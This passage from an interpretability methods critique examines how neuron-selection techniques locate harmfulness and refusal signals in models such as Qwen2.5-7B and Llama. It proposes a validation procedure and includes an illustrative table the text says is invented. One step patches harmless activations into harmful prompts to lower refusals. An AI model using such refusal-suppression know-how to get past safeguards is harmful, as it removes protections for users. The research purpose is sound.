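| | Tripwire, large | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0 | 24.1% | 7.40 | 0% |
| | Probe, strict cut-off | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
| | Probe, looser cut-off | 15,808 | 0.2% | 3.88 | 62.5% |
| | Tripwire, small | 1,000 | 5.3% | 7.02 | 8.0% |
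| | Tripwire, large | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

Tripwire's small sets preserve answer quality best and cause the least over-refusal, but they are also much smaller than the probes' sets. Even the strict probe sets have 1.4 to 4.3 times as many neurons as Tripwire's large sets. The sizes are closest on Llama-2-7B, where the strict probe set has 3,589 neurons and Tripwire's large set has 2,503. Answer quality is similar there, but Tripwire's set allows fewer harmful answers and causes more over-refusal (15.0% against 8.8%). Tripwire's large set also causes more over-refusal than the looser probe set on Llama-3.1-8B, and the same amount as the strict probe set on Qwen2.5-7B.

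The test would be fairer if it took the same number of neurons under each rule and included a random set. The detector also accounts for much of how well Tripwire preserves answer quality in its main results. For the large set on Qwen2.5-7B, answer quality is 7.36 with the detector and 5.87 without it.

Tripwire scores each neuron separately, so a near-duplicate doesn't lower a neuron's score. But Zhao and colleagues do not report selecting neurons again from new prompts, so the stability of their sets is unknown. The ranking probably has no clear gap at the cut-off, since some sets contain 1,001 or 2,503 neurons, presumably because of ties. With 200 prompts per class, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.01, so new prompts could easily reorder the neurons near the cut-off.

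### What false-discovery control leaves out

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that harmful and benign activations "differ statistically on almost every neuron", so a significance test rules out few neurons. Correcting for multiple tests hardly changes this, because the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold loosens as more neurons pass. If 80% of the tests are significant, the threshold is $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$, close to the usual 0.05 for a single test. With 400 prompts, a neuron can then pass with a correlation of only about 0.10 with the label, or an AUROC of roughly 0.56. With more prompts, even weaker neurons would pass. Most of the selection must therefore come from the ranking and the filter for general-purpose neurons.

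The test also can't rule out neurons that respond to something other than harmfulness. It limits only false discoveries, which here are neurons whose average activation doesn't truly differ between the two kinds of prompt. Neuron Q's activation does differ, so it counts as a true discovery however strict the test is. Q would also pass the third step if the exam questions contained no "how to" questions, and its AUROC of 0.95 would rank it above neuron H, at 0.90. Stability selection and knockoffs have the same limitation, because Q does predict the label.

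The third step would filter out Q if the comparison prompts were harmless "how to" questions instead of exam questions. Q's average activation is 0.95 on the harmful prompts in the earlier example, 0.05 on the benign ones and 1 on harmless "how to" questions, so $\rho$ is about 1.06 for Q, compared with 0 for H. Repeating the filter with harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and then with harmless questions on sensitive topics, would test whether a neuron responds to those features rather than to harmfulness.

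A neuron's reliable association with the label also doesn't show what happens when a researcher changes the neuron. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that correlations, significance tests and probe weights don't in general determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary prompts show how a model responds only to the combinations of activations they produce, and an intervention may produce others.

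They also tested this on SAE features in four settings. A linear probe correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's output in only 17% to 35% of cases, while an estimate from the model's gradients was correct in 91% to 97%. The probe may have failed partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only on earlier tokens. The experiments didn't cover neurons or harmfulness, but the proof doesn't depend on either.

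### A checking procedure for a harm probe

Suppose a team has 2,000 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, 400 from each of five sources, and an L1 probe with a fixed penalty selects about ten of a model's 348,160 neurons. The team could check those neurons as follows.

1. **Set aside one whole source.** *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* did something similar by selecting coordinates without one family of text generators and then testing on that family. Probes on the selected coordinates kept 86% to 94% of the accuracy of probes on all coordinates.

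2. **Resample the other 1,600 pairs.** The team splits them into two halves 50 times and fits the probe to both halves, keeping matched pairs and near-duplicate prompts in the same half. It then repeats the selection with each source left out in turn, with new harmless prompts, and with a new seed. For each change, it reports set sizes, Jaccard overlaps and every neuron's selection frequency.

3. **Compare the overlaps with more than one chance level.** Random sets of ten almost never share a neuron, so almost any method can beat that level. A harder comparison is to shuffle the labels among prompts with similar phrasing and refit. Any neuron that the probe selects both times may be responding to phrasing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann offer another check, which is to scramble most variables across examples while keeping their correlations with each other. Any scrambled neuron that passes the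 cut-off is a known false selection.

4. **Look at what replaces a dropped neuron.** Using correlations from unrelated text, the team groups the neurons into clusters and reports each cluster's selection frequency. If the replacements usually come from the same cluster, the signal is stable even though the individual neurons are not.

5. **Test rival explanations.** The team calculates $\rho$ for each neuron on harmless "how to" questions, harmless prompts with alarming words, and harmless questions on sensitive topics.

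6. **Intervene on the source set aside in step 1.** For each harmful prompt, the team patches in the selected neurons' activations from its harmless partner and measures refusals in complete responses. It does the same with unselected near-duplicates, as Cavus and colleagues proposed, with random neurons from the same layers whose activations change by a similar amount, and with the selected neurons and near-duplicates together.

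The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Neuron A | Neurons B, C and D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 97% | 34%, 33% and 33% | 98% |
| Selection frequency of its cluster | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| $\rho$ on harmless prompts with alarming words | 0.1 | 0.1 each | 0.9 |
| Fall in refusals when patched alone | 12 points | 4 points each | 6 points |
| Fall when the whole cluster is patched | 12 points | 15 points | 6 points |
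| Fall for matched random neurons | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

To support the detection claim, a probe must have a high AUROC on the held-out source, including against harmless prompts with alarming words. A probe on neurons A to D could pass this test. Neuron E could do well on the matched pairs but would flag many of these harmless prompts, because it responds to the alarming words.

The team has the strongest case for localising harmfulness to neuron A, because the probe almost always selects it and no other neuron takes its place. They could also localise it to B, C and D as a group, but not to any one of them. Neuron E is just as stable as A, but it responds to alarming words rather than to harmfulness.

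Patching each of the five neurons affects refusals clearly more than patching matched random neurons, which supports a causal claim about all five. B, C and D have equal effects, so there is no causal reason to prefer whichever one the original probe selected. For neuron E, the causal claim is that alarming words make the model refuse, which may be true even if E does not encode harm.
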